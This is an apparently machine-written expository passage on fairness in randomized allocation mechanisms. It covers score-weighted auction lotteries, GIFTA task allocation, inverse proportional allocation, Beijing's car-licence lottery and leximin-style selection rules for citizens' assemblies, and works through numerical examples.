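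Tibshirani notes that dual ascent is guaranteed to converge only under strong conditions. Neural networks don't satisfy them, so the seller has to check on the statistics half whether the trained scores meet the limit.

The group condition does not limit how unequal the chances are within a group. For example, a score equal to the bid raised to the power 20 also never falls as the bid rises, and with the right factor for B it gives both groups equal welfare. But the top bidder in each group would then have about 99 percent of that group's chance. This is practically the group lottery, and its social welfare is close to 6.67 instead of 5.45. Training that maximised social welfare under the group condition alone would therefore move back towards the group lottery. To prevent that, the seller must either limit the differences within groups too, by adding another penalty to the training, or restrict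 the scores to functions that cannot become so steep.

### From the statistics half to the auction half

The scores equalize the groups' welfare in the statistics half but may not in the auction half, where the groups' valuations may differ. For example, the split used for the Group Probability Mechanism put A's bidder with a valuation of 8 and B's bidders with valuations of 5 and 2 in the statistics half. Equal welfare in that half requires a factor for B of 64/29, or about 2.2. With this factor, expected welfare in the auction half is 5.08 for group A and 1.55 for group B. The Group Probability Mechanism came closer to equal welfare on the same split, with 3.85 for A and 2.46 for B.

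Most of the error arises because Group A has one member in the statistics half and two in the auction half, and a sum over members grows with their number. A seller can avoid this source of error by splitting each group evenly between the halves.

A score-weighted lottery has an advantage over the Group Probability Mechanism in large groups, because a group's welfare depends on sums over all its members and the law of large numbers applies directly. With scores proportional to bids, this requires only that the average squared valuation be finite, so valuations need no upper limit. Suppose two groups have exponentially distributed valuations averaging 5, and each has 500 members in each half. After the split, each group's welfare is about 5, and the difference between them averages about 0.8. With 5,000 members in each half, it averages about 0.25. Under the Group Probability Mechanism, the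 difference would stay at several units however large the groups became.

The comparison reverses when valuations have an upper limit. In the experiment with groups of 100 and 900, splitting both evenly and using scores proportional to bids would give each group a welfare of about 3.0 and an average difference of about 0.45. The Group Probability Mechanism keeps the difference below 0.1, because the highest valuations in two halves of a group are much closer together than the sums of squared valuations in those halves.

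With the Pareto valuations used earlier, the average squared valuation is infinite, so this argument fails. It would hold with a flatter score, such as the square root of the bid.

### Keeping a bidder's own bid out of the score function

Suppose a bidder's score s never falls as their bid rises, and the others' total score R stays fixed. Then the bidder's chance of winning, s/(s + R), never falls either, and the payment formula makes the lottery truthful. Truthfulness also requires that the score function not change with the bid of anyone it will score.

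Suppose the seller does not use the statistics half and instead sets group B's factor from the live bids, as the sum of A's squared bids divided by the sum of B's squared bids. With truthful bids, the factor is again 180/45 = 4. If A's top bidder bids 7 instead of 10, the factor drops to 129/45, or about 2.9. Their chance of winning falls only from 15.2 to 13.9 percent, while their price, calculated as if the factor were fixed, falls from 4.73 to 3.33. Their expected utility therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

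No payments can make the rule truthful, because a bidder's chance of winning can fall as their bid rises. If A's top bidder bid 20, B's factor would be 10.7 and the bidder's chance of winning would be only 13.4 percent, less than with a bid of 10.

Computing each bidder's score function from everyone else's bids does not help, because a bidder would still influence the others' functions and, through them, the total R that determines the chance of winning.

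The Group Score Mechanism is truthful if the seller fixes the scores' weights using the statistics half, whose members cannot win, before using any bid from the other half. The hypernetworks that produce the weights could violate this condition. In the design they come from, they take the current state as input, and the natural equivalent in an auction would be the list of current bids. If the networks read the bids they are about to score, the absolute value at the end does not ensure truthfulness. It makes the score rise with the bid for given weights, but the bid could also raise or lower the weights.

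Even with fixed weights, the rule in its basic form is truthful only in expectation, because the winner's price depends on the winner's own bid. A seller can remove this weakness without changing anyone's chances:

1. Before opening the bids, draw an independent random number for each bidder from the exponential distribution.
2. Divide each bidder's score by their number.
3. Give the item to the bidder with the highest result, at the lowest bid that would still have won.

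By a standard property of exponential random numbers, each bidder wins with a probability equal to their score divided by the total. Once the seller has drawn the numbers, the procedure is a second-price auction with handicaps, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy whatever the draw. For example, if the number for A's second bidder is 0.5, their score of 8 becomes 8 / 0.5 = 16. If the next-highest result is 13.3, they win and pay 13.3 × 0.5 = 6.67. The price varies with the draw but averages 3.83 when this bidder wins, as in the table.

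Neither version stops people from entering twice. If A's top bidder registers under two names and bids 10 with each, the bidder's chance of winning rises from 15 to 26 percent and their expected utility from 0.80 to 1.38. A bidder gains nothing from a second name in a second-price auction. Score-weighted lotteries therefore require the seller to check bidders' identities as well as their groups.

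### The reverse version for workers

Zhao and colleagues use a score-weighted lottery in GIFTA (Group and Individual Fair Task Allocation), their reverse auction for tasks, where each bid is the cost at which a worker would do a task. Each task has a publicly known value to the buyer, and no bid may exceed it. A worker's costs can differ from task to task, and one worker can win several tasks.

GIFTA keeps the group draw, then selects a worker from that group with probability inversely proportional to their bid. If the group's three workers bid 2, 4 and 8, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so their chances of selection are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

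The payment follows the same logic as in an auction, with the direction reversed. Let x(b) be the chance of winning with a bid of b, and let V be the task's value. A winning worker receives

b + (1/x(b)) × ∫ x(y) dy, with the integral running from b to V.

The integral is the worker's expected utility, the area under the chance curve to the right of the worker's cost. The next table shows the results when the task is worth 10 to the buyer and the buyer has drawn this group.

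| Worker's cost | Chance of winning | Payment if they win | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/7 | 6.66 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 8.08 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 1/7 | 9.81 | 0.26 |

No payment can exceed the task's value V, a property Zhao and colleagues call budget feasibility. The chance of winning never rises with the bid, so the integral is at most (V − b) × x(b), and the payment is at most b + (V − b) = V.

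GIFTA needs a limit on bids. Archer and Tardos's *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* showed that a rule for agents with private costs can be truthful and guarantee them against a loss only if the area under the curve of each agent's chance of selection against its bid is finite. In GIFTA, this chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/b for high bids b, so without a limit the area would be infinite and no finite payment would be enough. Archer and Tardos had already met this problem with a rule that opens each facility with a probability inversely proportional to its cost, and they required the costs to lie in a known interval.

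The limit also makes pay depend on the buyer's valuation. If the task were worth 100 and the workers stayed the same, the worker with a cost of 2 would receive 16.42 on winning instead of 6.66. In a reverse second-price auction, that worker would receive 4 in either case.

### Learning the group chances

GIFTA learns the groups' chances from a random half of the workers, as the Group Probability Mechanism does, but it simulates the lottery instead of looking at the best bid. For each group and each task, the buyer runs the lottery on the group's members in the learning half and records the expected cost and the members' total expected utility. The buyer then chooses the group chances with the lowest total cost such that no two groups' utilities differ by more than ε.

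Suppose there is one task worth 10, and the learning half contains the group above and a second group with costs of 5, 6 and 8. The first group has an expected cost of 3.43 and a total utility of 4.09, and the second has 6.10 and 3.19. With ε = 0, the buyer draws the first group 44 percent of the time and the second 56 percent, for an expected cost of 4.93. The costlier group wins more often because its members earn less when they win.

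When there are several tasks, the condition applies to each group's total utility across all of them. If one group is cheaper at translation and the other at data entry, the buyer may be able to give each group the task it does more cheaply and still satisfy the condition. Equalising utility task by task would force the buyer to give some work to the costlier group.

Zhao and colleagues also use dual ascent for this step. Here it splits the problem by task, a technique Tibshirani calls dual decomposition, because the buyer can handle each task independently once the prices on the fairness limits are set. In the one-task example, a price of λ on the first group's lead in utility raises that group's cost to 3.43 + 4.09λ and lowers the other's to 6.10 − 3.19λ. The two costs are equal when λ is about 0.37.

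Below that price, the best choice is always to give the task to the first group, and above it, always to the second. The fair mixture of 44 and 56 percent is never the single best choice at any price, but it can emerge as the average over many rounds in which the price hovers around 0.37. Zhao and colleagues describe repeating the steps until they converge, but because the problem is linear, the last round can be a poor answer even after the price has settled. An ordinary linear-programming solver would find the mixture directly.

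### Why similar workers have similar chances

Zhao and colleagues require that, for any two workers in the same group, the chances of winning a task differ by at most the difference between their bids divided by the higher bid. For bids of 4 and 8, the limit is 1/2, and the chances above differ by only 1/7.

The proof is short. Let b be the lower of two bids in the drawn group and b′ the higher. The sum of all the weights is at least the sum of these two workers' weights, so the difference between their chances is at most

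(1/b − 1/b′) / (1/b + 1/b′) = (b′ − b)/(b′ + b)

which is no more than (b′ − b)/b′, the limit. Multiplying both chances by the group's chance of being drawn only shrinks the difference.

The same argument works for the Group Score Mechanism when scores are proportional to bids, because a group's total score is at least the sum of any two scores in it. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* derives a bound of the same form for a proportional rule, but it compares web users rather than bidders. It rejects the rule because welfare declines as advertisers join.

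The proof compares workers who are both in the allocation half, but the definition averages over all the mechanism's random choices, including the split, so the condition can fail in very small groups. Suppose a group has two workers with costs of 9 and 9.9, a task is worth 10, and ε is 0. Each worker is equally likely to land in either half, and the other group's learning half always has a total utility of 0.5.

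If only the worker with a cost of 9.9 is in the learning half, the group's utility there is 0.1, so the buyer draws the group with probability 5/6, and the worker with a cost of 9 then wins. If the two workers trade places, the learned utility is 1 and the group's chance is 1/3. Each of these splits has a probability of 1/4, so they alone create a difference of 1/8 between the two workers' chances, which exceeds the limit of 0.9/9.9, or 1/11. In larger groups, one worker has little effect on the learned chances, so the problem is smaller.

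### What Zhao and colleagues prove and measure

According to their theorem, GIFTA is truthful in expectation, never leaves a truthful worker expecting a loss, and never pays more than a task's value. The theorem also establishes the similarity condition within groups and the group guarantee for large numbers of workers.

Zhao and colleagues compare GIFTA in simulations with the reverse second-price auction, which gives each task to the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. GIFTA produces much smaller differences between groups, and relaxing ε lowers the total cost of the work. They call the increase in cost over the auction modest but give no figure in the text. In the example with costs of 2, 4 and 8, the expected cost within the group is 3.43, compared with 2 under the auction, so the increase depends heavily on how widely workers' costs vary.

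The largest difference in the chance of winning between two members of the same group is 1.0 in the auction and close to zero in GIFTA. Any rule that picks its winner without randomness produces a difference of 1.0. GIFTA's figure is harder to interpret because such differences shrink as more workers take part, and the paper does not say how many did. Regardless of the number, a worker with a cost of 2 is four times as likely to win as a worker in the same group with a cost of 8.

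## What it costs to give every bidder a chance

In the running example, a score-weighted lottery gives each of the six bidders a positive expected benefit. To do this, it often gives the item to someone who values it much less than the top bidder does, and it charges that winner little. The next table compares it with the other rules. The free lottery in the last row picks group A with probability 1/3 and group B with probability 2/3, so that the groups have equal welfare, and then gives each member of the chosen group the same chance.

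| Rule | Social welfare | Revenue | Bidders' total expected utility | Bidders with zero expected utility | Largest within-group gap in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Group lottery | 6.67 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Score-weighted lottery | 5.45 | 2.52 | 2.93 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Free lottery within groups | 4.89 | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0.67 |

Moving from the group lottery to scores lowers social welfare by 1.21 and revenue by 2.81. The bidders gain the difference of 1.60.

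All six bidders have even higher expected utility in the free lottery. Each group's top bidder gets 1.11, compared with 0.80 or 0.85 under scores, and each group's lowest bidder gets 0.44, compared with 0.12 or 0.13. The case for scores over a free lottery therefore depends on the 0.57 of extra welfare and on what the seller does with the revenue.

### The simulations

Jia and colleagues measured these costs with 1,000 simulated bidders, split into two groups of 100 and 900, 300 and 700, or 500 each. In the main setting, valuations were spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the first group and from 0 to 8 in the second. Another setting lowered the second group's limit to 4, and two more used bell-shaped distributions. They tested five values of ε from 0.5 to 1.5 and averaged each result over 100 runs.

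The next table shows results for groups of 100 and 900 in the main setting, with losses measured against the second-price auction. The Group Score Mechanism uses scores that increase linearly with the bid.

| Rule | Welfare lost | Revenue lost | Largest within-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | – | – | 10 |
| Group Probability Mechanism | 12.91% | 12.94% | 5 |
| Group Score Mechanism | 39.21% | 39.38% | 0.2 |

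The group guarantee costs 13 percent, and the seller loses 39 percent by also giving every bidder a chance. Jia and colleagues call the cost of fairness small, which is reasonable for the first figure but not the second. They also found that a looser ε raises welfare and revenue but widens the gaps between individuals, and that both mechanisms lose more when the groups' valuations are further apart.

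### Reproducing the results by hand

The welfare losses follow from the winners' average valuations. With linear scores, a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to their valuation, so the average valuation of a winner from a group is the sum of the group's squared valuations divided by the sum of its valuations. If valuations range evenly from 0 to h, the average squared valuation is h²/3 and the average valuation is h/2. The winner's average valuation is therefore two thirds of h, which is 6.67 in the small group and 5.33 in the large one.

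With ε = 1, the small group is allowed to lead by 1 in expected welfare, so it wins 53 percent of the time and social welfare is 6.04. The second-price auction achieves about 9.90, the expected top valuation among the 100. The loss is 39 percent, and for all five values of ε it is between 38.5 and 39.6 percent, a range that includes the reported 39.21 percent.

The same method gives a loss of about 10 percent for the Group Probability Mechanism, less than the reported 12.91 percent. The difference could be due to chance, because the 100 runs appear to reuse a single set of valuations for each pair of group sizes.

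The largest gaps also fit. Under the Group Probability Mechanism with ε = 1, the small group's top bidder in the auction half has a valuation of about 9.8 and a 50 percent chance, for an expected value of 4.95. Under linear scores, that bidder's chance is about 2 percent and their expected value is 0.20. Averaging over the random split as well would halve both expected values. The lowest bidder's expected value is practically zero under either mechanism, so the gap is the top bidder's expected value.

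The gap therefore closes almost entirely because the top bidder's expected value falls. In the small group, expected value rises only from 0 to 0.05 for a member with a valuation of 5, and from 0 to 0.002 for one with a valuation of 1.

The comparison is more favourable when measured by expected utility. Under the Group Probability Mechanism, the top bidder wins half the time but pays the second-highest bid, which is only about 0.2 below their valuation, so their expected utility is 0.10. Under linear scores, they rarely win but pay only half their valuation when they do, and their expected utility is again 0.10. The large group's top bidder also does equally well under both mechanisms. Everyone else in the auction half gains from linear scores, and the bidders' total expected utility rises from about 0.1 to 3.0, while the seller bears the loss.

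### The reported revenue

That conclusion conflicts with the revenue loss of 39.38 percent that Jia and colleagues report. Under their own payment formula, the loss should be about 70 percent.

When scores are proportional to bids, a winner never pays more than half their valuation, as the prices in the running example illustrate. The learned scores may also include a constant that is the same for every bidder in a group. This constant can't raise the payment above half, because bidders don't pay for the chance of winning they would have had with a bid of zero.

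Revenue is therefore at most 3.02, half of the social welfare of 6.04, while the second-price auction raises about 9.80. The seller loses at least 69 percent of that revenue. Of the 6.8 lost, 3.9 disappears because the item goes to people who value it less, and 2.9 goes to the bidders.

The reported losses would instead mean a social welfare of about 6.02 and a revenue of about 5.94. Winners would pay almost everything the item is worth to them, leaving bidders a total expected utility of 0.08, less than in the second-price auction. Either the simulation charged such prices, and truthful bidding was not optimal in it, or the revenue figure is wrong. In both cases, a seller considering linear scores can expect to lose about 70 percent of revenue.

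### Steeper and flatter scores

A steeper score function shifts chances towards high bidders and recovers some of the loss. Jia and colleagues compared four functions: the bid itself, its square, its exponential, and the logarithm of the bid plus 1. The exponential gave the highest welfare and revenue, followed by the square, the bid itself and the logarithm. The order was reversed for the gaps between individuals.

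The paper shows these results only as charts, but the averages used above give their approximate sizes. The next table assumes groups of 100 and 900 with exactly equal welfare, and its revenue figures are calculated with the payment formula.

| Score | Welfare lost | Revenue lost | Largest within-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of (bid + 1) | 46% | 81% | 0.13 |
| Bid | 40% | 70% | 0.17 |
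| Square of the bid | 33% | 55% | 0.25 |
| Exponential of the bid | 21% | 30% | 0.76 |

The exponential score keeps its cost low by giving most bidders very little chance, so it is a worse compromise than it looks. In the small group, about ten of the 50 bidders in the auction half have valuations above 8, and together they have 86 percent of the group's chance. A bidder with a valuation of 5 has about 7 percent of the chance an equal split would give.

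With an exponential or logarithmic score, bidders' chances also depend on the currency unit. If bidders entered the same amounts in cents instead of dollars, every extra cent would multiply an exponential score by 2.7, and the highest bidder in the auction half would nearly always win. A logarithmic score would make the chances more equal. A score that is a power of the bid, such as the bid or its square, gives the same chances in any currency.

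### Why proportional rules can lose nearly everything

In these simulations, adding bidders barely changes the loss from linear scores, because valuations have an upper limit and the average winner stays at two thirds of it. In general, there is no such floor. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* gives an example in which one bidder values the item at 1 and k others value it at x, which is less than 1. If chances are proportional to bids, social welfare is

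(1 + kx²) / (1 + kx)

When the top bidder values the item at 1 and 100 rivals each value it at 0.1, the top bidder wins only one time in eleven, and social welfare is 0.18 instead of 1. With 10,000 rivals at 0.01, welfare falls to 0.02. The rivals' tiny chances add up, so one of them nearly always wins. The paper notes that any rule that makes winning chances proportional to a fixed function of the bids has the same weakness in the worst case.

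Less extreme distributions have the problem too. If valuations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, the average winner under linear scores has a valuation of 10, however many people bid. The top valuation among 1,000 bidders is about 37, so the lottery loses 73 percent of social welfare. With a million bidders, it loses 86 percent.

### Inverse proportional allocation

The paper's alternative is inverse proportional allocation. It starts by giving every bidder a 100 percent chance, which is far too much in total, and then takes chances away until they add up to 1. Each bidder gives up an amount proportional to 1/v^ℓ, where v is the bid and ℓ is a positive number that the seller chooses, so low bidders give up more. Bidders who would have to give up more than their whole chance drop out with nothing. If m bidders remain, bidder i wins with probability

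1 − (m − 1) × vᵢ^(−ℓ) / Σⱼ vⱼ^(−ℓ)

where the sum runs over those m bidders.

With ℓ set to 1 and no group condition, the six bidders together have to give up five whole chances. The bidder with a valuation of 2 would have to give up 1.75, more than the one chance it has, so it drops out. The two bidders with valuations of 4 then drop out for the same reason. The remaining three, with valuations of 10, 8 and 5, give up two whole chances between them in proportion to 1/10, 1/8 and 1/5, which leaves them with chances of 9/17, 7/17 and 1/17. Social welfare is 8.88, compared with 6.82 when chances are proportional to bids.

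A higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning under this rule, so Myerson's payments make it truthful. The rule approaches an equal lottery as ℓ goes to zero and a highest-bid-wins auction as ℓ grows.

With ℓ = 1, social welfare is always at least three quarters of the top valuation, however many people bid. To see this, scale the valuations so that the highest is 1, and let w be the lowest valuation among the bidders who still have a chance. The bidder at w gives up at most 1. The top bidder gives up w times as much, which is at most w, and so wins with probability at least 1 − w. Anyone else who wins has a valuation of at least w. Social welfare is therefore at least 1 − w + w², which is smallest at w = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The general guarantee is

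1 − (1/(ℓ + 1)) × (ℓ/(ℓ + 1))^ℓ

or about 0.85 for ℓ = 2. In the example with 100 rivals at 0.1, setting ℓ to 1 gives the top bidder a 90 percent chance and a social welfare of 0.91, where the proportional rule gave 0.18.

The rule avoids the loss by excluding most bidders. With 1,000 bidders whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, setting ℓ to 1 reduces social welfare by only about 1.5 percent, but only about 45 bidders have any chance of winning. By the area formula, the rest have an expected utility of zero. The number of bidders with a chance grows only with the square root of the total number of bidders.

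The paper does not count this as a defect, because its fairness condition covers web users rather than bidders. If every advertiser's bids for two users differ by at most a factor λ, each advertiser's chances of reaching those users may differ by at most 1 − λ^(−2ℓ). With ℓ = 1 and bids within 10 percent of each other, that limit is 0.17. The condition does not protect similar bidders in this way, so in the example above the bidder with a valuation of 5 has a chance of 1/17 and the two with valuations of 4 have none.

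The paper tests the rule on Yahoo's bid records for its 1,000 most popular search terms in 2002 and 2003. It treats each search term as a user and compares pairs of terms that attracted mostly the same advertisers. In at least 30 percent of pairs, the highest-bid-wins rule gave an advertiser a certain win on one term and no chance on the other, even when the bids were nearly identical. Under inverse proportional allocation, the difference in chances was at most 0.15 for 90 percent of pairs in the month the paper reports.

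Welfare was more than 98 percent of the maximum with ℓ = 2.5, and more than 92 percent even with ℓ = 0.1, where the guarantee is only about 28 percent. The proportional rule, tuned to be about equally fair to users, had lower welfare in every case except auctions with two advertisers, and it did rapidly worse as the number of advertisers grew. However, these auctions had few bidders per term, and the bids probably understate what the advertisements were worth because Yahoo charged winners their own bids at the time.

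A seller who wants both the high welfare of inverse proportional allocation and a chance for every bidder can mix it with an equal lottery. The paper's capped rule, a version of this, uses inverse proportional allocation with probability c and otherwise picks a bidder at random. It keeps at least a fraction c of the welfare guarantee.

With c = 0.8, the mixture gives each of the six bidders at least a 1/30 chance of winning, and social welfare is 8.21, compared with 6.82 in a lottery with chances proportional to bids. The bidder with a valuation of 2 has an expected utility of 0.067 in the mixture, slightly more than the 0.062 in the lottery. The lottery thus has lower social welfare without doing more for the lowest bidder, but it does more for the two middle bidders, whose valuations are 4 and who each have an expected utility of 0.25, compared with 0.13 in the mixture.

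### Car licences in Beijing and Shanghai

Chinese cities provide field evidence on what is lost through random allocation. Beijing and Shanghai both limit the number of new cars, but Shanghai auctions its licences and Beijing has used a free lottery since 2011. Caixin's *Beijing to Add 80,000 NEV Quotas to Revive Lagging Car Sales* (2026) puts Beijing's total for this year at 180,000, including an extra 80,000 for new energy vehicles, which are mostly electric. Beijing still allocates ordinary plates by lottery every June and December, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Foreigners' Application for Car Plates in Beijing*.

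In Shanghai's November auction, 20,384 people bid for 4,229 license plates. *11月份沪牌拍卖结果公布* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, gives an average price of 93,779 yuan and a lowest winning bid of 93,700 yuan. The city took in about 397 million yuan, and about four in five bidders did not get a plate.

Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, estimated that Beijing's lottery for car licences reduced social welfare by 30 billion yuan, or nearly $5 billion, in 2012. Selling the same licences at a uniform price would have raised nearly 20 billion yuan for the city, more than it spent on public transport subsidies.

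*Better Lucky Than Rich?* (Li, 2014), an earlier version of the study, puts the losses somewhat higher, at 36 billion yuan in welfare and 21 billion in revenue. It uses car sales in four cities, two of which had no limits on licences, to estimate what households would have paid for a licence. Its model predicted a market price of 53,020 yuan in Shanghai for 2012, close to the lowest winning bid there of 52,800.

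In Beijing, the 259,800 licences would have been worth 48.35 billion yuan to the buyers who valued them most. They were worth 5.39 billion to the lottery's winners, or 11 percent as much. An equal lottery among bidders with evenly spread valuations would keep about half of the maximum value. Beijing's lottery kept much less because a minority of households would have paid far more than the rest. Simulations with evenly spread valuations understate the loss from a lottery in such cases.

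The lottery had one advantage that would not arise when allocating a painting or a flat. People who would pay more for a licence tend to drive more and buy cars that use more fuel. The estimated cost of congestion and pollution from the licensed cars over 15 years was 33 billion yuan under the lottery and 40 billion under an auction. The saving of 7 billion offset only about a sixth of the 43 billion lost through misallocation.

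These estimates give each yuan the same weight, whoever would pay it, so they overstate the loss if high bids reflect wealth as much as need. This objection applies less to the lost revenue, because the city could have spent it on people who lost out.

Qin, Quan and colleagues (2023), in *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy*, asked 937 lottery entrants what they would bid for a licence. They estimate that switching to an auction would produce a gain of about 32 billion yuan. This is close to Li's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because the figure conflicts with another of their estimates, that the lottery costs residents 26 billion yuan compared with letting everyone buy a car. Counting only what licences are worth to their holders, auctioning a limited number can't add more than 26 billion.

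The answers are also hard to interpret. Of the entrants, 57 percent said they would pay nothing for the licence, although they had entered a lottery to get it. Qin and colleagues interpret many of these zeros as protests against auctions, since 87 percent of respondents preferred the lottery.

A free lottery also attracts people who have little use for a licence yet. Liu, Li and Shen (2020), in *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, found that Beijing households enter at least four years earlier, on average, than they would without a limit on licences. They attribute over half of the lottery's welfare loss to differences in when households want a car and to the resulting early entry. Qin and colleagues report that as the pool grew, the chance of winning, though still equal for everyone, fell from 9.4 percent in January 2011 to less than 0.2 percent by the end of 2019.

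Guangzhou auctions some of its licences and allocates the rest by lottery. Huang and Wen (2019), in *Auction–Lottery Hybrid Mechanisms*, estimated that this hybrid keeps 83 percent of the efficiency and 52 percent of the revenue of a pure auction, and improves their measure of equity 25-fold. The equity ratio could be large simply because a pure auction scores close to zero, so the first two figures are more informative. They also found that the hybrid would do better if people who lost the auction could still enter the lottery.

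## Selection under group quotas: raising the lowest chance

An equal lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves the mix of winners to luck. That does not work for a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who study a policy question and recommend what to do. Two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Because the panel should resemble the population, organisers set quotas for traits such as sex, age, education and sometimes opinion on the issue.

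Nobody bids or pays for a seat, so a volunteer's expected benefit depends only on the chance of getting one. In the auctions above, a group guarantee could leave most members of each group with an expected utility of zero. Quotas can have a similar effect, leaving many volunteers with little or no chance of a seat.

### How quotas can shut a volunteer out

Organisers start by inviting a large random sample of the population. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 2 to 5 percent typically agree to take part, and that some groups agree far more often than others. Those who agree form the pool, from which the organisers draw a panel of fixed size. The number of panel members with each trait must lie between a lower and an upper quota, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. A panel that meets all the quotas is valid.

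Each of these quotas covers a single trait, so quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee young women a fair share of seats, as noted in the 2020 paper.

Suppose a panel of four is to advise on a road toll. Two members must be graduates and two non-graduates, and two must support the toll and two oppose it. The pool has 42 people: 20 graduate supporters, 20 non-graduate opponents, one graduate opponent and one non-graduate supporter. The quotas can be met only if the graduate opponent and the non-graduate supporter both serve or neither does. There are 190 × 190 = 36,100 valid panels without these two people and 20 × 20 = 400 with both. If the organisers pick a valid panel at random, these two each have a 1.1 percent chance of serving, compared with 9.9 percent for each of the others.

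The organisers could avoid this inequality by drawing a panel with both of these people 2 times in 21, which would give all 42 volunteers the same chance, 9.5 percent.

### Raising the lowest chance

Older selection software did not take such differences into account. It filled the panel one person at a time, drawing at random from those who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tests one widely used program of this type, Legacy, on ten real pools. In nine of them, Legacy gave some volunteers a close-to-zero chance of being selected.

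Their alternative sets each volunteer's chance of selection deliberately. A maximin lottery makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas permit. Leximin then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible without reducing the lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on. This approach applies the max-min idea to individuals, while Bachmat and Livni Navon apply it to groups.

The number of valid panels is usually too large to list, so the program builds the lottery gradually, using a technique called column generation. It finds the fairest lottery over a few valid panels, adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no further panel helps. Organisers can then round the result to a list of, say, 1,000 panels, publish it, and draw a three-digit number in public. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting the panels they are on.

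The next table shows five of the ten pools. The equal chance is the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers. The figures for Legacy are upper limits estimated from 10,000 simulated draws.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
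| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Of by For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across all ten pools, leximin's lowest chance was between 26 and 65 percent of the equal chance. In the median pool, 46 percent of volunteers had a smaller chance under Legacy than anyone had under leximin. The Gini index was 5 to 16 percentage points lower under leximin than under Legacy in nine pools and barely different in the tenth. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used leximin for more than 40 panels.

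Another possible goal, which the 2020 paper adopts, is equal chances across the whole population, including people who never received an invitation. A person who is half as likely to accept an invitation should then have twice the chance of being selected once in the pool. On this view, part of the inequality within the pool corrects for unequal willingness to volunteer. The organisers would have to estimate that willingness, which the paper does by comparing the pool with survey data on the general public.

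### What leximin does to the highest chance

Leximin raises low chances without regard for high ones. Suppose 19 graduate opponents, instead of one, volunteer for the road-toll panel, so the pool has 60 people. Every valid panel still contains as many graduate opponents as non-graduate supporters, and there is still only one non-graduate supporter, so that person's chance must be 19 times the chance of each graduate opponent. Leximin gives each graduate opponent a 5.1 percent chance and the non-graduate supporter a 97.4 percent chance.

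Volunteers report their own traits, so high chances like this give them a reason to lie. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, describe a ten-person panel on climate policy with two seats for people less concerned about the climate and eight for people more concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of selection, or about 8 percent. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40 percent chance. Nobody can check a person's level of concern, and the lie can take a seat from the less concerned group.

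No rule can meet the quotas and fully remove the incentive to lie about one's group, because members of a group that rarely volunteers need higher chances of selection to fill its seats. But the amount a person can gain by lying depends on the rule. Flanigan and colleagues prove that under leximin, a single liar can raise their chance of selection from zero to one, however large the pool.

In the road-toll example, someone in the pool can gain by lying. Suppose the pool of 60 really contains 20 graduate opponents and no non-graduate supporters. No valid panel can include a graduate opponent, so all 20 have no chance of selection. If one of them claims to be a non-graduate supporter, the pool looks the same as the one above, and leximin gives the liar a 97.4 percent chance. A panel that includes the liar looks balanced but actually has three graduates and three opponents of the toll.

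Organisers report that people who misstate their traits usually act alone and claim to belong to marginalised groups, mostly where the claim is hard to check (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024, *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*).

### Limiting the highest chance

The minimax rule makes the highest chance as low as possible. In the road-toll pool of 60, it cuts the non-graduate supporter's chance to 9.5 percent. Each graduate opponent has only a 0.5 percent chance, because the ratio of 19 to 1 still applies. In a model where the quotas hold on average, the 2023 paper proves that a liar's gain under minimax shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of volunteers, and that no rule can do better.

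Minimax does not limit how low a volunteer's chance can fall, and the result is often worse than in this example. Baharav and Flanigan tested it on nine real pools. In eight of them, it left at least one volunteer with almost no chance, although other lotteries could have given everyone a real chance.

Their own rule, Goldilocks, penalises both extremes. With k seats and n volunteers, it minimises

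(highest chance)/(k/n) + γ × (k/n)/(lowest chance)

where γ sets how much weight low chances receive, and is normally 1. In the road-toll pool, the equal chance k/n is 6.7 percent. Goldilocks gives the non-graduate supporter 29.1 percent, which is 4.4 times the equal chance, and each graduate opponent 1.5 percent, which is the equal chance divided by 4.4. It splits the unavoidable factor of 19 evenly between the two ends, and 4.4 is the square root of 19.

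In seven of the nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. In the worst pool, its lowest chance was 30 percent below the best possible and its highest was 38 percent above. Leximin's highest chance in that pool was 3.5 times the best possible. In four of the pools, the quotas require at least one particular volunteer to be on every panel, so no rule can bring the highest chance below 100 percent.

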